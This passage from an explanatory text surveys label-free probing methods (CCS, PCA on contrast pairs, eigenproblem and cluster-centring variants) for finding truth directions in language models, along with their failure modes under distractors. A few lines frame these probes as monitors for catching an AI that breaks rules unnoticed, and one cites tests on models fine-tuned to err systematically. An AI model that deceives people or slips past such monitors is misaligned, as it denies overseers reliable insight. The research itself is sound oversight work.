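PCA on single statements finds a truth direction only if no other feature varies more than truth does. Marks and Tegmark met this condition by controlling the content of their statements, which required labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) instead suppressed nuisance features by giving a model each question twice, with opposite answers, and comparing the two activations. Their main method for finding a direction from these pairs, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that the two answers can't both be right. PCA on the differences between paired activations does almost as well.

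### What subtraction removes

A researcher can turn the question "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of them is true, in the loose sense that its answer is right, and the researcher doesn't have to know which. This works for any question with two mutually exclusive answers. For the film review "I loved this movie", Burns and colleagues asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative, then made one text with each answer.

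Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation is the sum of a part for the question (its topic, wording and length), a part for the final word, and a part for truth. The truth part is δ/2 if the answer is right and −δ/2 if it is wrong. For the cats question:

activation with "Yes" = question + yes + δ/2

activation with "No" = question + no − δ/2

difference = (yes − no) + δ

The question part cancels, however much it varies between questions. If the right answer is "No", the difference is (yes − no) − δ. So across a set of questions, the differences vary only in the sign of δ.

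In the earlier invented example, PCA found a nuisance feature with a variance of 9 instead of truth, because a gap of 4 between true and false statements in a balanced set contributed a variance of only 4. In the differences between paired statements, truth takes the values 4 and −4, which gives a variance of 16. If the nuisance feature has the same value in both members of each pair, as a shared topic would, its variance drops to 0 and PCA finds truth. If its two values are unrelated, its variance doubles to 18 and PCA still finds the nuisance feature. More generally, if the two values have a correlation of r, the variance is 18(1 − r), so truth is the first component when r is above 1/9.

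### Taking out "Yes" and "No"

CCS scores the two texts separately, so the final word is still a problem. A probe that only detected "Yes" would give every pair opposite scores without using any information about truth. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They also rescale the activations, which matters less.

This step leaves truth in place only if the right answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". When "Yes" is right for a share y of the questions, the average "Yes" activation includes a truth part of (2y − 1)δ/2, which the subtraction removes. The variance from truth that remains in the differences is

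4y(1 − y)|δ|²

which is |δ|² for a balanced set, 0.36|δ|² when "Yes" is right 90% of the time, and 0 when it is always right. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, and they needed the labels to do so.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested unbalanced training sets by asking Llama 3.1 8B whether proposed solutions to school mathematics problems were correct and varying the share of correct solutions. When every solution was correct, both CCS and PCA on the differences did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. When every solution was wrong, both methods did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. This surprised Canavan and colleagues, since the subtraction should remove truth equally well in both cases, and it suggests that the simple sum of parts is incomplete.

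### The two losses

CCS fits a linear probe that turns each centred activation x into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

Here θ is the direction, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to nearly 1 and large negative ones to nearly 0. The intention is for p(x) to be the probability that the text is true. Write p₊ for the output on the "Yes" text and p₋ for the output on the "No" text. CCS adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

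consistency loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A useless probe can minimise either loss alone. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has no consistency loss, because the two probabilities add up to 1, and one that outputs almost 0 for every text has almost no confidence loss. The sum of the two losses penalises both probes. Burns and colleagues fit the probe from ten random starting points and keep the result with the lowest loss, which also requires no labels.

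To answer a question, CCS averages p₊ and 1 − p₋ and picks "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this rule reduces to a simpler one. The average is above 0.5 exactly when p₊ is larger than p₋. Since σ always increases and b is the same for both texts, that happens exactly when

θ · (x₊ − x₋) > 0

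where x₊ and x₋ are the two centred activations. CCS therefore compares two texts and never has to judge one by itself. It can answer questions correctly even if the activations of true and false texts don't form two separate clouds, and Fry and colleagues show an example in which the probe's boundary fails to separate them.

They also advise against reading CCS's outputs as probabilities. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the answer. On one set of yes-no questions, CCS gave far more confident outputs for the encoder's activations than for the decoder's, but its accuracy was 52% with the encoder and 98% with the decoder.

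### Which side is true

Like PCA, CCS leaves the sign of its direction undetermined. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every p into 1 − p. If a pair's outputs add up to 1, this only swaps p₊ and p₋, and neither loss changes. Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two labellings was more accurate on the test set. This choice requires labels, and it ensures that accuracy can't fall below 50%.

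They also describe a way, in principle, to determine the sign without labels. Suppose the method puts "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" on opposite sides. One of the two must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the side it lands on is the false side. Joining them with "or" gives a true statement, which should land on the other side. This works only if the model can evaluate such compound statements and the direction still separates the true ones from the false ones.

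Vicidomini distinguishes the steps that need truth labels from those that don't. The study uses the direction along which the differences between paired statements have the largest average squared projection. Swapping the true and false statements in a pair changes its difference from d to −d but leaves the squared projection the same, so finding the direction doesn't depend on which statement is true. Writing the pairs does depend on this, because someone has to know, for example, that the Sun is a star and not a planet. Choosing the direction's sign and scoring the result also depend on it.

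Pairs that end in "Yes" and "No" take less information to build, since one of the two answers is right whatever the question. But Burns and colleagues also used other kinds of pairs. For two datasets of texts on many topics, they needed to know each text's correct topic in order to pair it with a wrong one.

### PCA on the differences

The PCA version uses neither loss. Burns and colleagues subtracted one centred activation from the other in each pair, ran PCA on the differences, and chose each answer by the sign of the projection onto the first component. They compared this method with CCS on six models, now several years old, and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. Most datasets had 1,000 examples, and they averaged the results over about nine prompts per dataset.

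| Method | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own output, calibrated | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| First principal component of the differences | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

The first row compares the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. Calibration shifts the threshold so that half of the predictions go to each answer. Without calibration, the accuracy is 62.8%. The averages leave out the model T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

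On average, CCS was 1.1 points more accurate than PCA, although PCA did better on RoBERTa (65.7% to 62.1%). CCS did better on T5 (71.5% to 68.3%) and by a much larger margin on T0 (77.6% to 65.3%). Both averages were more than 12 points below that of logistic regression, so the activations contained information about the right answers that neither method found.

A method that beats the model's output by a few points might recover little more than that output. Burns and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. They gave it product reviews and put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, so that the output at the last token should have contained little about the sentiment. CCS, using the activation at that token, was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the output. CCS also kept its accuracy when misleading examples made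 one model's answers worse.

When Fry and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and five datasets, PCA averaged 73.1% accuracy and CCS 71.1%. The two methods found very different directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.17, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, while directions from repeated runs of CCS averaged 0.78 with one another. A direction's accuracy on contrast pairs is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Even random directions averaged 64%, partly because the better of the two possible labellings was chosen. Fry and colleagues conclude that the paired data matter more than the choice of loss.

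### Confidence and opposition in one formula

In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, showed why PCA comes so close. Take any direction, and let A be the projection of the "Yes" activation onto it and B the projection of the "No" activation. Both average zero over the dataset, because Burns and colleagues centre the two sets separately. With E for the average over all pairs, the variance of the difference is

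Var(A − B) = E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] + E[B²] − 2E[AB]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which the confidence loss also rewards. The last term raises the total when A and B have opposite signs, which the consistency loss also rewards. PCA on the differences therefore favors directions that give confident, opposed scores, although its objective includes no logical constraint.

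If the two scores in every pair are 1 and −1, the variance of their difference is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If the two scores are always equal, it is 0. But a direction with unrelated scores and E[A²] = E[B²] = 3 has a variance of 6, so PCA ranks it above the direction with perfectly opposed scores. A nuisance feature that differs between the two texts can therefore rank higher just because its scores are large.

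Fry and colleagues tried adjusting the balance between the two goals. Their method minimises

w × E[(A + B)²] − (1 − w) × E[(A − B)²]

When w = 0, the method is PCA on the differences. A larger w adds a penalty when the scores of a statement and its opposite rise and fall together. With w chosen to imitate CCS, the direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with the CCS direction. With w chosen for accuracy, average accuracy was 75.6%, higher than for both CCS and PCA. However, choosing w for accuracy required labels, so this is not a fair comparison with methods that use none.

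### Consistency relative to variance

The confidence loss does more than rule out a constant output of 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on layer 16 of Llama 2-7B with each loss alone, using a confidence loss that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. On a version of the cities set, average accuracy was 98% with only the confidence loss and 70% with only the consistency loss. When they blocked the constant solution directly, by fixing the length of θ and removing directions in which the training activations did not vary, the consistency loss alone still reached only 67%.

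They suggest that consistency is easy to achieve in a direction along which the activations barely vary. If both scores are close to zero, so is their sum, and the two probabilities add up to about 1 whatever the texts contain. The confidence loss steers the probe away from such directions and towards those of high variance. On a set of film reviews, probes trained on the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations.

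EleutherAI's experiments also suggest that variance is useful. The researchers weighted the variance and opposition terms of the formula separately and tested the resulting probes on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Averaged over all layers with one kind of template, the best settings used only the variance term and gave an AUROC of 0.648. Weighting the two terms equally, which is equivalent to PCA on the differences, gave 0.611. The researchers had expected variance not to help, and they describe all the effects as small.

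Choosing the direction of highest variance favours a prominent nuisance feature over a faint record of truth. Burns and colleagues also objected that variance depends on a feature's scale. A model could store a feature at twice the size and halve it in the next layer, which would quadruple the variance without changing the output. Their alternative searches for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, whatever the distance between them. It averaged 70.2% accuracy, about the same as PCA.

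Schouten and Bloem argue that a good direction is one where the two scores cancel to an unusual degree given how much each varies. Three invented directions show how this changes the choice:

| Direction | E[A²] | E[B²] | E[AB] | Variance of sum | Variance of difference | −2E[AB] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4 | 4 | −3 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Large nuisance feature | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
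| Almost no variation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

A search for consistency alone picks the last direction, because it has the smallest variance of the sum. PCA picks the nuisance feature, because it has the largest variance of the difference. Truth ranks first only in the final column, which is the variance of the difference minus the variance it would have if the two scores were unrelated, E[A²] + E[B²].

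To find the best direction among all possible ones, Schouten and Bloem put the centred "Yes" activations in the rows of a matrix X₊ and the "No" activations in the matching rows of X₋. Let D = X₊ − X₋ hold the differences, and let X hold all the rows of both matrices. Their difference version solves the eigenproblem

(DᵀD − XᵀX)v = μv

Multiplying out DᵀD gives X₊ᵀX₊ + X₋ᵀX₋ − X₊ᵀX₋ − X₋ᵀX₊. The first two terms equal XᵀX, so they cancel, leaving

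−(X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊)v = μv

An eigenvector v is a direction that the matrix only scales or reverses, and its eigenvalue μ is the scaling factor. If v has length one, μ equals the sum of −2AB over all pairs, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction with the strongest opposition. Starting from the sums X₊ + X₋ instead gives the same eigenvectors in reverse order. A ratio version, which divides by the variance instead of subtracting it, usually performs about as well.

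The difference version solves an eigenproblem exactly, so its result, unlike that of CCS, doesn't depend on a random starting point. On a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of CCS at the answer token ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starts, while the difference version gave 82%. However, the calculation yields only one direction, and the direction that best separates true from false activations need not be the one along which an activation must move for the model to treat a false statement as true.

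### When truth is the second component

Schouten and Bloem compared the eigenproblem with PCA on the differences at the answer token and at the full stop after it. The table gives the accuracy for four of their nine datasets.

| Set | First component, answer | First component, full stop | Best of the next four components, full stop | Difference version, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99% | 51% | 97% (second) | 99% |
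| Number comparisons | 100% | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 93% |
| Product reviews | 94% | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% |
| Spanish translations | 98% | 99% | 61% (fifth) | 99% |

For the Spanish translations, the first component works about equally well at the answer and at the full stop. For the other three sets, it is close to perfect at the answer but near chance at the full stop. Truth is still easy to read at the full stop, but another difference between the paired texts varies more. Schouten and Bloem suggest that PCA picks a direction with high overall variance. The eigenproblem discounts that variance and recovers truth in all three sets.

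PCA can work at the full stop. Vicidomini applied it there to 45 pairs of well-known facts in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The leading direction of the differences had an AUROC of 0.938 on pairs left out of the fit, compared with 0.989 for a probe trained with labels.

### Sentiment in the COPA pairs

Neither approach worked well on COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. A typical question is whether a shirt more likely shrank because someone poured bleach on it or because someone put it in the dryer. At the answer token, CCS scored between 51% and 68% over the 30 starts, with a median of 55%, and the first eigenvector scored 53%.

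Schouten and Bloem looked at the items with the most extreme scores on that eigenvector. Choices describing something bad scored high, and those describing something good or harmless scored low. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the guests going hungry scored 3.2 and the guests being gracious scored −2.3. Correct answers appeared at both ends. Burning dinner, the likely cause of a smoke alarm, scored 3.1, while putting the shirt in the dryer scored −2.2. In an item about a burglar breaking into a house, neither choice was clearly worse, and both scored close to zero.

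The two choices in a COPA item often differ in sentiment as well as in plausibility, and subtracting one activation from the other preserves both differences. The first eigenvector tracked sentiment. The second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best run of CCS, so the model contained relevant information. Burns and colleagues had used COPA as an example of CCS working well on UnifiedQA, which suggests that the model, as well as the dataset, affects which difference is stronger.

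The eigenvalues can reveal this kind of problem before anyone checks the answers. If the paired texts differ in only one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was for the product reviews. In COPA, two eigenvalues stood out. The eigenvalues declined more gradually in the set about whether one sentence follows from another. In general, they were more spread out on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. A researcher can also vary two features on purpose and recover both, as Schouten and Bloem did with truth and negation.

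However, the eigenvalues don't show which feature each eigenvector represents. Schouten and Bloem had to read the examples to recognise sentiment, and they needed labels to confirm that the second eigenvector predicted the right answers. Even a single dominant eigenvalue doesn't guarantee that the feature is truth, since *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that other features can minimise the CCS losses just as well.

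## Truth or merely the most prominent feature

Burns and colleagues wanted their method to find truth in particular, not just any split in the activations. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model's record of truth obeys rules of consistency. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true.
2. Few other features in a model obey these rules.
3. A direction that gives the two texts in each pair opposite, confident scores is therefore truth, or one of a few candidates that a researcher can check.

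If this argument holds, researchers could find out what a model has learned about questions that no person can answer. Most criticism concerns the claim that few other features are consistent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a Google DeepMind study, disputes it with a general proof about the CCS losses and with experiments in which label-free methods found something other than the right answers.

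### A perfect score for any feature

The proof is short. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest. Now define a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Its losses are

consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0

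The confidence loss is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. Both p₊ and 1 − p₋ equal h, so their average is also h. The probe answers "Yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of words, and no probe can have a lower loss.

The researchers also prove that for any probe, even one that answers every question correctly, and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss. The proof constructs it by replacing both outputs p with 1 − p on each question where the answers differ. For instance, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which still differs from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss is still 0.01. The proof needs a small correction to the confidence loss, which originally rewarded outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1.

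The two proofs show that a low loss alone is not evidence that a probe has found truth. They don't show which probe CCS will find in practice, because they allow a probe to compute anything. But CCS fits a linear probe to activations, and a model may not represent the number of words in a form a linear probe can use. If CCS does find truth, it must be because truth is easier for a linear probe to find than the alternatives. Whether it is easier depends on the model, the prompt and how the probe is trained.

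### Banana, Shed and Alice

The experiments tested whether PCA finds the most prominent feature rather than truth. In one, the researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest, using the same word for both prompts in a pair.

Without the added words, CCS, PCA on the differences and k-means (a method that sorts points into groups around central points) all classified the reviews well. When the words were added, accuracy dropped to about 50%, or chance. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, and CCS did so perfectly from many of its 50 random starting points. The PCA plot still showed the reviews' sentiment, but as a smaller split within the Banana and Shed groups.

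PCA still worked when the task was to identify the topic of a text, because the right answer lay along the first principal component and the distractor, an added word, lay along the second. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was also more resistant to the distractor.

Another experiment replaced the word "Banana", which is unlikely to end examples in real datasets, with a more natural distractor. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then stated her opinion of the review, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. For T5-FLAN-XXL, the prompt had to state her opinion five times instead of once to produce this effect.

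The direction may only represent whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. This is a simpler explanation than that the methods found a simulated character's beliefs. Under either explanation, the direction doesn't represent the right answer.

In a subtler version, Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified, but the examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then matched her wrong answers about companies while classifying other topics correctly. PCA and k-means still gave mostly right answers.

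### Why a shared word survives subtraction

The Banana result seems impossible at first, because the added word is the same in both texts of a pair and should cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. A probe that only detected "Banana" would also give both texts the same score, so its consistency loss would be high.

The explanation is that a model can also represent the exclusive-or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. For the film reviews, let

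- s be 1 if the text ends with the label "positive" and −1 if the label is "negative"
- b be 1 if the added word is "Banana" and −1 if it is "Shed"
- t be 1 if the review really is positive and −1 if it isn't.

The product sb is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. It therefore carries the same information as the XOR. Suppose the activation contains

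s·u + b·v + sb·w + st·δ/2

where u, v and w are the vectors for the label, the added word and their XOR. The last term is truth, because a text is true when its label matches the review. Subtracting the "negative" activation from the "positive" one gives

2u + 2b·w + t·δ

The term for the word alone, b·v, cancels as expected, and centring removes 2u, which is the same for every pair. But 2b·w remains, and its sign depends on the word. If the two words and the two right answers are equally common and independent, and w is at right angles to δ, the word contributes a variance of 4|w|² to the differences, while truth contributes |δ|². The first principal component therefore separates the pairs by word instead of by truth whenever w is more than half as long as δ.

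Truth and the added word both survive the subtraction because each appears in the activation in combination with the label, and so changes sign between the two texts. Removing every such combination wouldn't solve the problem, because it would remove truth as well.

### Alice and Bob among the cities

This explanation requires the model to have a separate direction for the XOR. If one axis of a graph is "positive" or "negative" and the other is "Banana" or "Shed", the four combinations form the corners of a square, and the XOR groups each corner with the one opposite it. No straight line can separate the two pairs, so a linear probe needs a third dimension.

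Rohin Shah of DeepMind proposed that models do represent XORs of arbitrary features. Samuel Marks of *The Geometry of Truth* thought the claim "absolutely bonkers" and set out to disprove it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) gives two reasons for doubt. The number of XORs grows exponentially with the number of features, so storing them all would take a huge amount of space. They would also make probes unreliable. If a probe for truth were trained only on statements about geography, truth and the XOR of truth with "about geography" would be indistinguishable, so the probe would rely on both. On other subjects the two would favor opposite answers, and if they were equally prominent, accuracy would fall to 50%. But in practice, probes often work on new subjects to some extent.

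Marks tested the claim on the city statements and their negations. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and each negation had the same name as its original. The XOR of "said by Alice" and "contains 'not'" had no obvious use in the model, LLaMA-2-13B, but a linear probe at layer 14 detected it almost perfectly. It still did after Marks centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, which made the word "not" itself undetectable. Marks found the same in every case tested and conceded that Shah had been right.

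The PCA plots help explain why both sides had evidence. The presence of "not" was visible along the first component and the speaker's name along the third, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth component onwards. An XOR this faint would do little harm to an ordinary probe, and a truth probe that Marks trained on Alice's statements did work on Bob's. It can matter much more with contrast pairs, because subtraction and centring remove the stronger features that would otherwise hide it.

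It is unclear why models represent these XORs. Marks tested a copy of the model with shuffled weights and concluded that the XORs do not arise just by chance in a high-dimensional space. A commenter on Marks's post suggested that a model might represent one feature slightly differently when the other is present. A probe could use even a small difference to detect the XOR, as long as the difference was consistent. The effect may also vary between models. Another commenter tried a different model with speakers' names and product reviews, and detected the XOR with at most 75% accuracy. That is weak evidence that the model represents the XOR, because a probe for "at least one of the two features is present" would also be right in three of the four combinations.

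Marks also uses XORs to question the original successes of CCS. A film review that contains "great" is usually positive, so the XOR of "contains 'great'" and "ends in 'positive'" would often identify the right label without the model evaluating the claim. This objection applies less to the curated city statements, because no single word in them predicts the answer. Schouten and Bloem's success on cities is better evidence that a label-free method can find truth, or at least the association between city and country.

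### Centring each cluster separately

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, try to remove distractors without knowing what they are. Their method has four steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. In the formula above, every term that contains s cancels, leaving only b·v, the term for the added word.
2. Sort these averages into clusters with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself. Ideally, one cluster contains all the Banana pairs and another all the Shed pairs.
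3. Centre and rescale the "positive" activations within each cluster, and do the same for the "negative" ones. In the Banana cluster, b is always 1, so the differences are 2u + 2w + t·δ. The first two terms are the same for every pair, and centring removes them both.
4. Run CCS or PCA as usual.

They repeated two of the DeepMind experiments on Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracy on review sentiment with a distractor present.

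| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS, ordinary centring | 53% | 56% |
| CCS, centring by cluster | 77% | 77% |
| PCA, ordinary centring | 51% | 68% |
| PCA, centring by cluster | 81% | 69% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94% | 85% |

Centring by cluster helped a lot in three of the four comparisons, but it never matched the labelled probe. Laurito and colleagues also found Alice's opinion less distracting than the DeepMind researchers had found it. They could not reproduce the result about companies in any of three models.

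The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. This is a strong assumption for film reviews, because both texts contain the same review and a model could easily represent its sentiment in both activations. If the clusters then separated positive reviews from negative ones, t would be the same throughout each cluster, and centring would remove truth along with the distractor. Laurito and colleagues think the assumption holds in practice but say it needs more study.

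Canavan and colleagues also found that the remedy failed on another task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, with a note attributing one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Centring by cluster made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA.

Centring by cluster also does not help when the wording of the prompt changes how prominent truth is. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B about common claims and misconceptions. PCA was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate with a prompt about a professor who interprets every claim literally. Centring by cluster changed neither figure. Logistic regression scored 81% with both prompts, so the information was equally available to a labelled probe.

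### When almost every answer is "Yes"

Centring causes a different problem when one answer is right much more often than the other. The imbalance makes truth less prominent, as the variance formula for contrast pairs showed, and it can also reverse the answers to individual questions, even when the method has found exactly the right direction.

Suppose the two activations in a pair are 4 apart along the truth direction on average, but by less for some questions and more for others. Before centring, the difference is positive when the right answer is "Yes" and negative when it is "No". If "Yes" is right 90% of the time, the average difference is

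0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2

and centring subtracts 3.2 from every pair. A question whose right answer is "Yes" and whose gap is only 3 ends up at −0.2, so the method answers "No". If "Yes" were always right, centring would subtract the full 4. The sign would then show only whether a pair had a larger gap than average.

Label-free methods are a natural choice for detecting rare failures, where the data is very unbalanced. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on Marks and Tegmark's larger_than set, which contains only comparisons of numbers, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on the 8B model. The label-free methods were also weak on balanced data, so imbalance doesn't fully explain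 their low scores. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the same experiments, attributes the weakness on balanced data partly to features such as the length of the answer.

### Twenty directions or one

The original CCS results were not necessarily an accident. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, an older model trained only to predict text, using the datasets on which a labelled probe was at least 90% accurate. A single CCS probe trained on all these datasets did about as well as separate probes. So CCS found a feature that the datasets share, rather than just a different quirk in each, although that feature could still be something other than truth.

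Roger's other results are less favourable. On some easy datasets, random directions were right 75% of the time on average, so 50% is too low a baseline. Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, and that a little extra information would be enough to identify the right one. Roger ran CCS 20 times, each time requiring a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly. For UnifiedQA, it went from 92% in the first run to 91% in the second.

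Burns replied that these directions needn't represent different features, because there are many ways to divide two groups that are far apart. If every true text lay at (1, 1, ..., 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, ..., −1), each coordinate would separate them perfectly, and the coordinates are at right angles to each other, but there would be only one difference between the groups. This seems right, so counting directions is a poor way to count features. Roger also found that removing the difference-in-means direction reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign of a single truth-like feature, but it is not strong evidence, because two groups with the same average are hard for any linear probe to separate.

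A more serious finding is that CCS probes often scored both texts in a pair as true or both as false when tested on pairs outside the training data. Their CCS loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. They still chose the right answer in most cases, because CCS only compares the two scores. Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and described CCS as a way of finding clusters. With this reply, Burns reasonably defends the method's usefulness but gives up the argument that a direction is likely to represent truth because its scores are consistent.

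### Common belief and a speaker's claims

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA-30B and report that the methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". In some cases, CCS learned a feature unrelated to truth. They also argue that better engineering would probably not be enough, because a probe can be perfectly consistent without identifying truth.

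If everyone has an opinion on a question, the share of people who believe a statement and the share who believe its negation add up to 1. A probe for common belief would therefore have no consistency loss, and its confidence loss would be low wherever most people agree. The same goes for a probe for what a particular speaker would say, unless the speaker contradicts themselves. Both features would be useful to models, which are trained to predict text by many different people. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* mentions the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people as examples of useful features.

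Adding more rules would exclude some of these rivals. For instance, 60% of people might believe one statement and 60% another, while only 20% believe both. Majority opinion then breaks the rule that two true statements joined by "and" make a true statement. But the beliefs of a single well-informed character could satisfy every rule of logic and still be wrong about the facts. The DeepMind researchers expect future methods based on consistency to have the same problem, because powerful models can probably simulate the beliefs of such characters.

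Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They reject several arguments that models have none, and point out that keeping track of the truth often helps a system achieve other goals. In their view, whether a particular model does so is mostly an empirical question that these methods can't yet answer.

### Newer label-free methods

More recent work has not solved the problem. Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, PCA, prompt-based methods and methods that combine many probes. In the mathematics task, the note about the professor's answer lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. One would expect this pattern if the loss of accuracy depends on how prominent the distractor is.

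They also used political statements in which factual correctness and political leaning were uncorrelated. Although the prompt asked explicitly whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements more by politics than by correctness, including the probe trained on labelled number comparisons. The exceptions were weighted combinations of many principal components, but these picked up the distractor, toxicity, in a similar test on news comments. The prompt in that test asked about sexual content, and most methods detected toxicity at least as well.

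Internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method from 2025, searches for a set of true and false labels instead of a direction. It looks for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Canavan and colleagues tested a related method that needs less compute, in which the model labels some examples, uses them as a guide for labelling more, and repeats the process. It was the only method that was not misled by the distractor in the news comments, but it failed on the political statements. Given political opinions with no factual answer, it ended up labelling all the liberal ones as correct. Political leaning is also a coherent pattern, so labels based on it are easy to predict from one another.

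The researchers could detect these failures because they had the right answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that nobody would have those answers in the most important applications, such as catching an AI that breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice, so a method could fail there without anyone realising. Researchers can still plant a distractor, as in the Banana experiment, and check whether the method finds it. But passing this test only shows that the method can ignore that distractor.

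## Negation and the number of dimensions truth takes up

Marks and Tegmark compared the direction that separates true from false city statements in LLaMA-2-13B with the direction that separates their negations. In early layers the two directions are opposite, so true city statements lie on the same side as false negations. At layer 12 they are nearly perpendicular. In later layers they align, and one direction puts the true statements of both sets on the same side.

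### Two features that "not" pulls apart

Marks and Tegmark explain the change with two features. One tracks truth in both sets, while the other tracks truth in the affirmative set and falsehood in the negated set. Their example of the second is "close association", such as the link between Paris and France. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth but leaves this association the same.

The two sets should separate in the same direction if only truth varies strongly in the activations, and in opposite directions if only association does. If both vary strongly, the lines of separation should cross at an angle, as they do at layer 12.

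This account predicts that training a probe on both sets will improve its accuracy on other datasets, because association then no longer predicts the label. Marks and Tegmark found this improvement, though most of it came from the negated Spanish translations. More surprisingly, adding smaller_than to larger_than also improved accuracy on other datasets, although neither set contains "not" or closely resembles those datasets. So a reversing feature need not involve negation.

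The second feature in the city sets could also be probability, which, like association, is positively correlated with truth in the affirmative sets and negatively correlated with it in the negated ones. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on the "likely" texts were accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on some other sets, especially those where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Association and probability are hard to separate here because a model gives closely associated words a high probability.

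### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

Bürger and colleagues put the idea of two features into an equation. They give each statement a truth value τ, which is 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and a polarity p, which is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. They then approximate its activation as

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

Here μ is the average activation over the statement's dataset. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements, but for negated ones it points the other way, from true to false.

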